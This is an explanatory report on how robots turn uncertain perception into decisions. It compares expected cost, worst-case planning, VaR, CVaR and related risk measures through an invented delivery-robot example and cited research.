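# Risk measures for robots that act on uncertain perception

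## How a robot gets from sensor readings to a decision

In robotics, a risk measure is a rule that turns the uncertain cost of an action into a single number. Robots need such a rule because they never know their surroundings exactly. A robot's software estimates what is around it from camera images, range readings from lidar (a sensor that times reflected laser pulses) and the outputs of learned models. The estimate leaves several possibilities open, and an action that is harmless in one can be disastrous in another. The choice of risk measure determines how much weight the disastrous possibilities get. Self-driving cars, delivery robots, drones and rescue robots all face this problem, and engineers have taken much of the mathematics for it from finance.

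### From sensor to action

The software of a self-driving car commonly has four parts: perception, prediction, planning and control (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, 2026). Perception turns raw sensor readings into objects with positions, speeds and class labels such as "cyclist". Prediction estimates each object's path over the next few seconds. Planning compares the vehicle's possible movements and picks one, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

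Information can get lost between these parts. A perception module may compute "pedestrian 0.6, cyclist 0.4" and pass on only "pedestrian". According to Shah and colleagues, most autonomous vehicles don't capture the uncertainty in what they perceive, even when some modules give highly uncertain outputs. They compared two prediction models built on the same backbone. Trajectron++ receives each road user's position and motion, while HAICU also receives the class probabilities that the perception module has already produced. HAICU was modestly more accurate. On a dataset that includes such probabilities, the best of five predicted paths missed the true path by an average of 0.72 m over three seconds with Trajectron++ and 0.63 m with HAICU. Over eight seconds, the errors grew to 5.62 m and 5.00 m, and the difference was no longer clearly larger than the statistical noise.

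*RCSP* (Han and Zhu, 2026) presents a planner of the same name for robots among moving obstacles. In each control step, the robot takes a range scan and updates its weights on a handful of simple guesses about how nearby obstacles move: standing still, moving slowly or fast, yielding, or pushing ahead. It uses those weights to draw a set of possible futures and simulates every candidate velocity against each one. It scores each velocity by its average progress towards the goal, minus a penalty for the worst share of the simulated futures. A separate filter then checks the highest-scoring velocity for immediate collisions before the robot moves.

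In simulated runs through bottlenecks, the filter that makes the last check before the motors mattered far more than the choice of risk measure. This planner reached the goal without a collision in all 60 runs. When Han and Zhu penalized average risk instead of the worst futures, the robot collided once. When they kept the original penalty but removed the filter, it collided in 47% of runs.

### What perceptual uncertainty covers

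"Perceptual uncertainty" covers several problems. The most familiar is noise, the scatter in repeated readings of the same thing. For example, a lidar pointed at a wall returns slightly different distances each time. Sensors also have blind spots. Laser pulses pass through glass, and a van can hide whatever is behind it, which engineers call occlusion. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) describes a simulated navigation test designed to imitate practical conditions. The lidar missed glass 18.8% of the time, partial occlusion hid 57.5% of the obstacles, and the robot's estimate of its own position drifted with a standard deviation of half a metre.

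Localisation error, an error in the robot's estimate of its own position, can corrupt everything else the robot perceives. For example, the robot may detect a mapped wall in a place its map shows as open floor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes the resulting confusion between fixed obstacles on the map and moving ones that are not on it.

Misclassification means mistaking what something is. A household robot, for example, may check from an image whether an object is in a basket before it plans the next step. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes how clutter, occlusion or a poor viewing angle can make that check wrong, with no confidence signal to warn the planner.

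Perception is less reliable in unfamiliar scenes, because a learned model has no category for an object absent from its training data. Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, points out that models often make overconfident errors in these conditions, and that these errors lead to planning failures. Extra sensors do not always help. Mohan found that sensor failures and misalignment can reduce the quality of leading camera-and-lidar systems by 5 to 16 percentage points, and that combining a good sensor with a corrupted one can be worse than using the good one alone. Overconfidence is especially damaging to a risk calculation. A planner can allow for a doubtful label if it receives the label's probability, but if a wrong label has a probability of 0.99, the planner will allow for almost no chance of error.

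Researchers also sort uncertainty by its origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, such as how far a wheel will slip on wet leaves. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge about a fixed fact, such as whether the ground behind a parked van is clear, which a robot can find out by driving around the van. Further observation can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

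Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can both arise in the same part of a robot. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) divides the sources of uncertainty into sensor-level ones (noise and occlusion) and model-level ones (limited training data, changed conditions and the built-in biases of neural networks). Lidar scatter and occlusion are both sensor-level sources, but the scatter is aleatoric and the occlusion is epistemic.

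### Belief and the dark patch

Planners that account for uncertainty use a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states of the robot and its surroundings. Pariente and Indelman (2026) observe in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* that a belief may assign significant probability to both safe and dangerous states. Planning with the whole distribution instead of a single best guess is called belief-space planning. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes it as a common approach to noisy perception, with uses that include exploration rovers and aerial robots.

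From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a delivery robot on a pavement detects a dark patch ahead. The patch may be a shadow, loose debris, or a drop such as an open cellar hatch. Suppose the camera image alone gives these probabilities of 0.65, 0.25 and 0.10. The robot's depth sensor then reports level ground. Depth readings over dark surfaces are poor, so suppose the sensor gives this report for 70% of shadows, 14% of debris patches and 10% of drops.

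Bayes' rule combines the two pieces of evidence. The robot multiplies each old probability by the chance of the new reading in that state, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one:

- shadow: 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.455
- debris: 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.035
- drop: 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010

The total is 0.5, so the new belief is shadow 0.91, debris 0.07 and drop 0.02. Between readings, a moving robot also updates its belief using a model of its own motion. When there are too many possible states to list, software often approximates the belief with weighted samples called particles.

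The robot can drive on or take a detour. Driving on has a cost of 0 if the patch is a shadow, 10 if it is debris and 200 if it is a drop. The detour has a cost of 5 in every case. The cost of driving on is therefore a cost variable, which is a random variable that represents the uncertain cost of an action, with higher values being worse.

| | Shadow | Debris | Drop | Expected cost | Worst case |
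|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | | |
| Cost of driving on | 0 | 10 | 200 | 4.7 | 200 |
| Cost of a detour | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The designer chooses the units of cost. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, give the example of a cost equal to the negative of the robot's smallest distance to any obstacle, so that passing close to an obstacle scores worse than staying far away. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, prefer money because it gives the final number a plain meaning. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that demands a deposit from the owner before the robot starts work, large enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the costs. The risk measure is the rule the agency uses to set the deposit. For driving over the dark patch, an agency that considers only the average cost would ask for 4.7,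 and one that considers only the worst case would ask for 200.

### Why the average can hide a disaster

The expected cost of an action is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. Driving on has an expected cost of 4.7, with 0.7 from debris and 4 from the drop. The detour costs 5, so a robot that minimises expected cost drives on.

Driving on is a defensible choice for an operator with a large fleet whose losses are exactly 200 per fall. Over a thousand such patches, always driving on costs about 4,700 and always detouring costs 5,000, so the operator saves about 300. But the same policy sends about 20 robots into a hole, and the average cost of 4.7 doesn't show this, because an action that cost exactly 4.7 every time would have the same average. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, say the key limitation of planning by averages is that it ignores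 every feature of the cost distribution except the mean. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a passenger in an autonomous car, who would hardly be reassured to hear that the car's average behaviour is not to crash.

The decision is also sensitive to small perception errors. Let p be the probability of a drop, and suppose any change in p is offset by an opposite change in the probability of a shadow. The expected cost of driving on is then 0.7 + 200p, which reaches 5 when p is 0.0215. An error of 0.0015 in p is enough to reverse the decision, so the robot's choice depends heavily on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

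One remedy is to keep using the average but raise the cost assigned to a fall. If that cost is 300 instead of 200, driving on has an expected cost of 6.7, and the detour becomes the better choice. Majumdar and Pavone accept that this adds some sensitivity to rare events, but they warn that it quickly becomes "cost function hacking" and can lead to irrational behaviour unless the designer is careful. The assigned cost also no longer matches the actual cost of a fall.

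### Why the worst case can stop a robot

Worst-case planning compares the largest possible cost of each action. Driving on could cost 200 and the detour cannot cost more than 5, so the robot takes the detour. That seems sensible for this patch, but the calculation does not use probabilities, so the robot would still take the detour if the chance of a drop were one in a million.

On a real street, no detour has a guaranteed cost of 5. If the detour also carries a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that costs 200, the two actions have the same worst case, and only staying put has a better one. Majumdar and Pavone write that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage".

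Wang and Chapman credit worst-case methods with tremendous success in aerospace. They consider the approach suitable when engineers can bound the disturbances with enough certainty, those bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting behaviour is not too cautious to use. Rubble and crowded pavements do not meet these conditions well. Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot in a debris-filled space that may find no feasible path if it plans for the worst case, but might enter places that end the mission if it plans by averages.

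Overestimating the probability of collision can have the same effect as worst-case planning. In a simulation in *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023), a robot with nine available actions had no feasible plan when it used an overly conservative estimate. With a larger set of actions, it reached the goal by a longer route that took 15 rounds of planning, compared with seven when it used the paper's own, tighter estimate.

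Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, studied the best-known form of this failure, the "freezing robot problem". As a robot predicts the paths of many pedestrians, the regions where they might be grow until they cover all the free space, and the planner rates every path as unsafe. Trautman showed that a robot can freeze even when it knows each person's path perfectly, for instance when people walk towards it shoulder to shoulder. The planner also needs to account for how people make room for one another. In 488 runs in a university cafeteria, a planner without a model of this cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner that had one. A less extreme risk measure can therefore prevent only some of the freezing.

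### Measures from finance

Measures that lie between the average and the worst case came to robotics from banking. In the late 1990s the main measure of financial risk was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio exceeds only with some small, fixed probability. In a talk called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath objected that VaR can discourage investors from spreading their money. A paper of the same title by Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, including Heath (1999), set out four properties that a good measure should have. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) gave a practical method for minimising conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, and noted that the method also applied outside finance. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee of bank regulators switched from VaR to CVaR for market risk only in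 2014.

Control engineers already had their own tradition of handling risk, which Akella and colleagues trace to a 1972 study by Howard and Matheson. That study used an exponential utility criterion, which in effect adds a penalty for variance to the average cost. Wang and Chapman report that this criterion remained the usual choice until the early 2000s, and that CVaR has since become more popular because it is easy to interpret and has a firm mathematical basis.

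Robotics researchers were applying CVaR to whole sequences of decisions by 2016, when *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* used it under the name "average value at risk". But a year later Majumdar and Pavone wrote that roboticists had given very little attention to which risk measure a robot should use. By 2024 there was enough work for Akella and colleagues to survey tail risk measures in planning, control and verification, with case studies of robots working underground.

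## Value at risk, conditional value at risk and the rules for choosing a measure

Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) both describe the high-cost tail of a cost distribution. The tail fraction, which many papers write as α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the distribution counts as the tail. At α = 0.1 the tail is the worst 10% of outcomes, and at α = 0.01 it is the worst 1%. Some papers give the confidence level, 1 − α, instead. Rockafellar and Uryasev name 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the common confidence levels in finance, which correspond to tail fractions of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01.

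### VaR and CVaR on the dark patch

VaR is the smallest number that the cost exceeds with probability at most α. For a cost variable Z:

VaR(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }

In the example of the delivery robot and the dark patch, the cost of driving on is 0 with probability 0.91 (shadow), 10 with probability 0.07 (debris) and 200 with probability 0.02 (drop). The cost exceeds 0 with probability 0.09, which is less than 0.1, so at α = 0.1 the VaR of driving on is 0. The detour always has a cost of 5, so its VaR is 5, and a robot that minimises VaR drives on.

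A limit on VaR is equivalent to a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a bad event. If an action's VaR is at most 0, its cost exceeds 0 with probability at most α. Chance constraints suit events that either happen or don't, such as collisions, and the designer doesn't have to assign a cost to them. However, as Majumdar and Pavone point out, chance constraints don't account for how far the cost exceeds the threshold. The VaR of driving on would still be 0 if a fall cost 200 million.

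CVaR is the average cost over the worst α of outcomes. To calculate it by hand, start with the most expensive outcome and work down until the probabilities add up to α. The drop supplies 0.02 and the debris 0.07. The missing 0.01 comes from the shadow:

(0.02 × 200 + 0.07 × 10 + 0.01 × 0) / 0.1 = 47

The CVaR of the detour is 5, so a robot that minimises CVaR takes the detour.

That last 0.01 is easy to get wrong. A common shortcut, which Akella and colleagues offer as the more intuitive reading, is to average all costs at or above VaR. This works for continuous distributions, but here VaR is 0 and no outcome costs less than 0, so the shortcut averages every outcome and gives 4.7. Averaging only the costs above VaR gives 52.2, which is also wrong. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008) explain in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* that one sometimes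 has to split an outcome that straddles the edge of the tail. A perception module that reports a few classes with a probability for each produces this kind of discrete distribution.

Rockafellar and Uryasev found a way to calculate CVaR without finding VaR first:

CVaR(Z) = min over c of { c + E[max(Z − c, 0)] / α }

One way to read the formula is to imagine that the robot's owner sets aside an amount c in advance. If the cost turns out higher than c, the owner pays 1/α times the excess, which is ten times the excess at α = 0.1. CVaR is the expected total payment under the best choice of c. For driving on:

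- c = 0 gives 0 + 4.7 / 0.1 = 47
- c = 10 gives 10 + (0.02 × 190) / 0.1 = 48
- c = 200 gives 200 + 0 = 200

The minimum is 47, at c = 0, which is also the VaR. This is no coincidence, since VaR always minimises the expression.

The formula lets a planner search over actions and values of c at the same time. If the cost is a convex function of the action, the combined problem is also convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best. For portfolios, Rockafellar and Uryasev replaced the distribution with random samples and solved the resulting problem by linear programming, a fast standard method. The accuracy then depends on how many samples fall in the tail.

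### Measures that use variance or exponentials

The mean-variance measure adds a multiple β of the variance to the expected cost:

E[Z] + β × Var[Z]

Driving on has a variance of about 785, so with β = 0.001 it scores 5.5 and the robot takes the detour. The weight β is hard to interpret because variance is in squared units. With β = 1, driving on scores about 790, nearly four times the worst possible cost.

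Entropic risk, the exponential criterion that control engineers have used since the 1970s, has a parameter γ. Higher positive values mean more caution:

(1/γ) × ln E[exp(γZ)]

The exponential inflates large costs far more than small ones, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of cost. Wang and Chapman, who write the parameter with the opposite sign, explain that the final value is close to E[Z] + (γ/2) × Var[Z] when γ is small enough. For driving on with γ = 0.001, the exact value is 5.12 and the approximation is 5.09. With γ = 0.01, the exact value is 12.7 but the approximation is only 8.6, because the rare fall starts to dominate the exponential.

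Entropic value at risk (EVaR) combines entropic risk with a tail fraction. For each positive γ, one takes the entropic risk and adds ln(1/α)/γ. EVaR is the lowest total that any γ can give. Akella and colleagues explain that it comes from the Chernoff inequality, a standard upper bound on tail probabilities, and that it is never lower than CVaR, which in turn is never lower than VaR. For driving on, the three measures give these values:

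| Tail fraction α | VaR | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 9.4 | 68 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 47 | 147 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 86 | 173 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

At α = 0.05, a robot that minimises VaR also takes the detour, but only because debris costs 10. The possibility of a fall doesn't affect VaR until α drops below 0.02, when VaR jumps to 200. CVaR rises continuously as α decreases.

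The choice of measure matters much less when costs follow a normal distribution. At α = 0.05, VaR is then the mean plus 1.64 standard deviations, and CVaR is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed that an investor with normally distributed losses and a binding target for the average return would choose the same portfolio whether they minimised variance, VaR or CVaR. The measures differ for the dark patch because a rare outcome there costs far more than the usual ones.

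### Six axioms

Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms that any sensible risk measure for a robot should satisfy. They explain each axiom in terms of the deposit that an imaginary Robot Certification Agency would demand.

- Monotonicity: if one action costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome, its risk is at least as high. A car that costs less to run than another in both sun and rain cannot need the larger deposit.
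- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost raises the risk by exactly that cost. A fixed toll of 3 adds 3 to the deposit.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying every cost by the same positive number multiplies the risk by that number. Stating costs in cents instead of euros therefore changes no decision.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks. Two robots together need no more than their two separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.
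- Comonotone additivity: if two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of the total equals the sum of the risks. Robots that fail under the same conditions get no discount.
- Law invariance: only the distribution of costs matters. If two outcomes are equally likely, it makes no difference which one costs 1 and which costs 10.

The first four axioms define a coherent risk measure. The table shows which axioms each measure satisfies. It includes the standard semideviation, which adds a penalty to the mean only for costs above it.

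| | Monotonicity | Translation invariance | Positive homogeneity | Subadditivity | Comonotone additivity | Law invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| EVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Standard semideviation | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
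| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Entropic risk | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Mean-variance | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The table differs from Majumdar and Pavone's in two places. It adds EVaR, which Akella and colleagues classify as coherent. It also lists mean-variance as both law invariant and translation invariant, while theirs lists only law invariance. Translation invariance holds because adding a constant to a cost raises its mean by that constant and leaves its variance unchanged.

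Two delivery robots at two unrelated dark patches show how VaR fails subadditivity. At α = 0.1, each robot's VaR for driving on is 0, so the separate VaRs add up to 0. But the chance that at least one robot meets debris or a drop is 17%, and the VaR of their combined cost is 10. An operator who added the separate VaRs would conclude that the fleet carried no risk. The separate CVaRs add up to 94, and the CVaR of the combined cost is 86.8. If the robots instead faced the same hazard and always incurred the same cost, the combined CVaR would be 94, as comonotone additivity requires.

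The measures that satisfy all six axioms are the weighted averages of CVaR at different tail fractions, which finance researchers call distortion risk measures. Expected cost is CVaR at α = 1, and the worst case is the limit of CVaR as α approaches 0. A designer who cares equally about ordinary performance and the worst tenth of outcomes could average expected cost and CVaR at α = 0.1, which gives 25.85 for driving on.

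### Two bad decisions

Majumdar and Pavone give two small examples of what can happen when a measure fails an axiom. In one, a robot chooses between two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 for controller A and 2, 2, 3 and 4 for controller B, so B is worse under the first disturbance and equal under the others. A robot that uses the mean-variance measure, which is the mean plus β times the variance, still chooses B when β = 1, because B has the lower score. A scores 2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75, and B scores 2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375.

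The error arises because variance counts unusually good results as risk, so controller A ranks below B because of the one disturbance in which it does better. The standard semideviation avoids this by counting only costs above the mean. With a weight of 1, it gives 3.29 for A and 3.39 for B, which is the sensible order.

In the other example, three outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first action costs 1, 2 or 3, and the second costs 1, 1.99 or 10 to the power 10. At α = 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first action and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimises VaR chooses the second and accepts a one-in-five chance of the largest cost to reduce VaR by 0.01. CVaR is about 2.67 for the first action and about 6.7 billion for the second.

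In *Risk-Averse Decision Making and Control*, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017) consider an uninsured driver with a 7.5% chance of a minor accident costing $2,500 and a 0.5% chance of a major one costing $10,000. At α = 0.05, VaR is $2,500 and CVaR is $3,250. If the major accident costs $1,000,000 instead, VaR is still $2,500 but CVaR rises to $102,250.

### CVaR as protection against wrong probabilities

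The calculations so far assume that the robot's belief is correct. Another definition of coherent measures, called the dual form, connects them to errors in that belief. Every coherent measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions, as if an adversary picked the most harmful distribution in the set before the robot calculated the average. The choice of measure determines the set.

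For CVaR, the adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still sum to one. At α = 0.1 the limit is a factor of ten. The adversary raises the drop from 0.02 to 0.2 and the debris from 0.07 to 0.7. That leaves 0.1 for the shadow, down from 0.91. The expected cost is then:

0.2 × 200 + 0.7 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 47

This gives 47 again. EVaR doesn't limit how much the adversary can change any single outcome's probability, but it limits the total change to ln(1/α) in relative entropy, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. Using most of that allowance on the drop raises its probability to about 0.73, which gives the EVaR of 147.

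The dual form guarantees that an action's true expected cost is no higher than its CVaR, provided that no outcome's true probability is more than 1/α times the robot's estimate. With α = 0.1, the perception system can understate the chance of a drop tenfold and the CVaR of 47 will still be an upper bound on the true expected cost.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) extends this result to a series of moves. The adversary can rescale the probabilities at every step, but the product of its scaling factors along the robot's path must stay within a budget, so the worst cannot happen at every step. With a budget of 1/α, the worst expected cost equals the CVaR of the total cost.

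The guarantee has a serious gap. The adversary cannot raise the probability of an outcome that the robot considers impossible, because ten times zero is still zero. Akella and colleagues state this as a condition on all coherent measures in their dual form. Suppose the perception module passes on only the label "shadow". The planner then assigns probability 1 to a shadow and 0 to both debris and a drop. CVaR at every tail fraction, EVaR and the worst case are all 0, so the robot drives on. A more cautious risk measure therefore cannot make up for a possibility that perception has left out.

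Very small probabilities cause a milder version of the same problem. If the robot estimates the chance of a drop at 0.001 when it is really 0.1, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 9, while the true expected cost is 20.7. The estimate is too low by a factor of 100, and CVaR at this α can increase the weight of a drop by at most a factor of ten.

A designer can add protection by considering several beliefs. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2024) takes the highest CVaR over a set of possible models of how the world changes. For the dark patch, suppose the designer trusts only that the probability of a drop is between 0.02 and 0.04, and assigns the remaining probability to a shadow. The highest CVaR in that range is 86. The set can also include a model that gives a supposedly impossible drop a positive probability, but only if someone thinks to include it.

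### Doubts about CVaR and the axioms

CVaR depends on the part of the distribution that is hardest to estimate. Sarykalin and colleagues prefer it when the model describes extreme losses correctly, but warn that VaR can perform better on new data when the model doesn't. VaR estimates are more stable because they ignore the size of the largest losses. If a stray reflection wrongly moves 0.01 of a robot's probability estimate from shadow to drop, the CVaR of driving on rises from 47 to 67, while VaR stays at 0. Sarykalin and colleagues suggest a mixture of CVaRs at different tail fractions as a compromise. Such a mixture also satisfies all six axioms.

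A robot can also perform badly when its designer optimises only the tail. In *Deep CPT-RL*, Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021) trained a simulated robot to cross a space with ten pedestrians who did not react to it. They started from one trained network and retrained its last layer for three goals: the average reward, the average over the worst 25% of runs (CVaR), and a score from cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people weigh gains, losses and rare events.

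In 5,000 test runs, the CVaR version reached its destination without a collision 2.8% of the time, compared with 29.4% for the average-reward version and 34.3% for the prospect-theory version. But the CVaR version was the best at avoiding very low rewards. Its reward at the first percentile was −0.029, compared with −0.172 for the average-reward version.

The reward probably explains much of this odd result. The robot earned points for progress and lost a little at every time step, and a collision ended the run without any further penalty. An early collision could therefore score better than a long run with little progress. Because the reward barely penalized collisions, the experiment is weak evidence against CVaR as a way to avoid them. It still shows that a robot can improve its worst scores while becoming useless at its task.

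Majumdar and Pavone expect their axioms of monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and law invariance to hold in any robotics application, but are less sure about subadditivity and comonotone additivity in low-level control. Their example is a humanoid robot with one cost for leaning away from the vertical and another for looking away from a target. The robot cannot move its torso and direct its gaze separately, so it is unclear what the sum of the two individual risks would mean. They leave open whether designers should drop or replace these two axioms for such tasks.

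Positive homogeneity is also open to question. Petrik and Ghavamzadeh describe a wider class, convex risk measures, that does not require it. For a small company, a loss ten times larger can be more than ten times as bad if it leads to bankruptcy. Entropic risk can represent this, but CVaR can do so only if the designer includes the bankruptcy in the costs.

### The case for using averages

A more basic objection is that a robot needs no special risk measure. According to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, one should give each outcome a value that reflects how good or bad it is and choose the action with the highest average value. If a fall is worse than the designer assumed, the designer should give it a lower value.

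The dark patch supports this argument. Taking every detour over 1,000 patches prevents about 20 falls and raises a fleet's total cost by 300. After allowing for the debris the fleet also avoids, preventing each fall costs 215. The detour is therefore not worth taking if the true cost of a fall is 200, and if the true cost is more than 215, ordinary averaging already favours the detour.

At α = 0.1, CVaR has the same effect here as multiplying the penalty for each harm by ten, which raises the penalty to 100 for debris and 2,000 for a fall. A supporter of expected utility would ask why anyone should state one penalty and then act on one ten times as large.

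Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, shows how much large numbers strengthen the argument. In one example, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing one person, while changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two. Changing lanes has the lower expected number of deaths (0.002 against 0.003), but Thoma suggests that many people would stay in lane to rule out killing two, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral.

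Now suppose a designer must decide 100,000 such cases at once. Always staying in lane leads to an expected 300 deaths, with less than a 0.1% chance of fewer than 250. Always changing lanes leads to an expected 200 deaths, with about a 0.7% chance of more than 250. At this scale, staying in lane, the choice that looks more cautious, almost certainly leads to more deaths.

Thoma's calculation assumes that there are many cases and that they are independent. With 1,000 independent dark patches, there is about a 35% chance that driving on will cost more in total than taking every detour, because the total depends on whether there happen to be 18 falls or 23. With 100,000 patches, the chance is below 0.1%. A large operator can rely on the average, but the owner of one robot may not be able to.

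Errors in perception are a bigger problem for the argument. Robots in a fleet usually share software, so they can share its mistakes. If the true chance of a drop is 0.03 instead of 0.02, the average loss from driving on is 6.7, and repeating the decision over 100,000 patches makes that loss more certain, because averaging over a fleet removes only the effect of independent bad luck. CVaR is attractive here because its dual form allows for probabilities that are wrong by a known factor.

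Petrik and Ghavamzadeh give an example in which insurance with a $2,000 deductible has an expected cost of $272, compared with $237.50 for going without insurance. An exponential utility function can justify buying the policy despite the higher expected cost, but they find such functions difficult to interpret and to elicit from people. They consider coherent measures easier to elicit but harder to use in sequences of decisions.

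There is also a moral reply. Expected utility theory can explain caution about money, because an extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, but Thoma points out that this explanation fails when the outcome is a number of lives and each life counts equally. In one example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 34% chance of saving three. The gamble saves more people on average, 1.02 against 1, but saving one person for certain does not seem wrong. In Thoma's view, a machine that stands in for an individual should be able to make the cautious choice, while one that stands in for a designer or regulator should choose the option with the best average outcome.

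The case for averaging is therefore strongest when one party bears the losses from many independent decisions, the loss assigned to each outcome is accurate, and the probabilities are well calibrated. Robots that act on learned perception often have poorly calibrated probabilities. CVaR is then easier to defend as protection against errors in these probabilities than as a way to express how much worse a fall is than its assigned loss.

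### Who should set the tail fraction and the price of harm

The usual tail fractions of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01 are conventions from finance, and they can be far too large for rare accidents. In Thoma's lane example, CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0.06 deaths for staying in lane and 0.04 for changing lanes. This ranks the two actions the same way as their plain averages, because every fatal outcome fits inside the worst 5% and CVaR therefore divides each average by 0.05. Setting α to 0.05 thus does not make the car especially careful about killing two people. The ranking reverses only when α is below 0.002.

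The dual form suggests a way to choose α from evidence. If field tests show that drops are up to five times as common as the perception system estimates, and other harmful outcomes are underestimated by no more than that factor, then α = 0.2 accounts for the error. Such calibration tests can settle only part of the choice, because they don't show how much additional caution people want when the probabilities are correct.

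The tail fraction and the costs assigned to harms also have to be set together. Suppose a regulator requires α = 0.1 but lets manufacturers choose the costs. If a manufacturer assigns 1 to debris and 20 to a fall, a tenth of the original figures, the CVaR of driving on is 4.7. The robot then drives over the patch, as it did when it minimised the average cost using the original figures.

Majumdar and Pavone can imagine regulators requiring officially approved risk measures, with a real agency taking the role of their fictional one. A common rule would make robots comparable and protect pedestrians, who cannot adjust the settings of the machines around them. But Thoma warns that central control involves governments and technology companies in decisions that individuals used to make and about which reasonable people disagree.

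The alternative is to let users choose, such as through a personal risk setting in a car. Thoma sees this as a way to respect disagreement, and notes that accidents affect users closely, since they may be in the vehicle and have to live with the memory. However, if many users choose cautious settings like those in the lane example, more people will almost certainly die overall. Users might also choose selfish settings even though everyone would prefer that nobody did. Responsibility also becomes hard to assign, because it seems unfair to blame designers for deaths that follow from users' settings, or to blame a user for a choice that makes sense only across a whole fleet.

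If users have no setting to adjust, designers can try to estimate what they would want. Majumdar, Pavone and colleagues have developed a method that infers a person's attitude to risk from their choices and represents it as a coherent measure. The restriction to coherent measures matters because people's actual preferences may violate the axioms. In prospect theory, for example, people give extra weight to rare good outcomes as well as rare bad ones, which is incompatible with subadditivity.

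Markowitz and colleagues also think imitating people may be only an intermediate step, because human decisions have known flaws. Their prospect-theory robot had the highest success rate in both tests. But with 11 to 15 pedestrians, more than in training, its first-percentile reward was −0.123, worse than the −0.066 of the robot trained on average reward.

Thoma suggests that designers who do not know a user's attitude to risk could adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. This is attractive when the user bears the risk, but less clearly so when caution moves the risk to someone else, such as a cyclist in the path of the detour. A single total cost does not record who suffers the harm. Thoma also points out that expected utility does not distinguish between harming a particular person for certain and tossing a fair coin to decide which of two people to harm. CVaR does not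 either if the cost variable only counts injuries, because the count is one in both cases. Whoever sets α and the cost of each outcome therefore also has to decide whether the cost variable should reflect how the risk is shared.

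## Turning what perception reports into a distribution of costs

The dark patch has three possible states and a short table of costs, so its cost variable is easy to write down. For most perception output, a planner must first derive the possible states of the world and their probabilities. It then computes what a candidate action would lead to in each state and what that result would cost.

### Class labels and positions

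Class probabilities are the easiest output to use, because the designer only has to supply a cost for each pair of class and action. *Robot Motions that Mitigate Uncertainty* (2024), a Virginia Tech dissertation, applies this idea to aerial images. A Bayesian deep learning model labels the terrain, the labels become a cost map for ground robots, and CVaR guides the choice of which robot to send to which destination.

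Detectors also estimate where an object is, often as a best guess with a covariance matrix, which describes how far off the guess may be in each direction. The robot's position is uncertain too. *A Closed-Loop Linear Covariance Framework for Vehicle Path Planning* (2021) combines the two uncertainties into one distribution for the vehicle's position relative to the obstacle, and uses it to calculate the probability of collision. When the two errors are independent, their variances add.

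Suppose the delivery robot plans to pass a bollard with a gap of 0.5 m. The standard deviation is 0.20 m for the robot's sideways position and 0.15 m for the bollard's. The variance of the gap is 0.04 + 0.0225 = 0.0625, so its standard deviation is 0.25 m. Contact is two standard deviations away from the expected gap, so its probability under a normal distribution is 2.3%.

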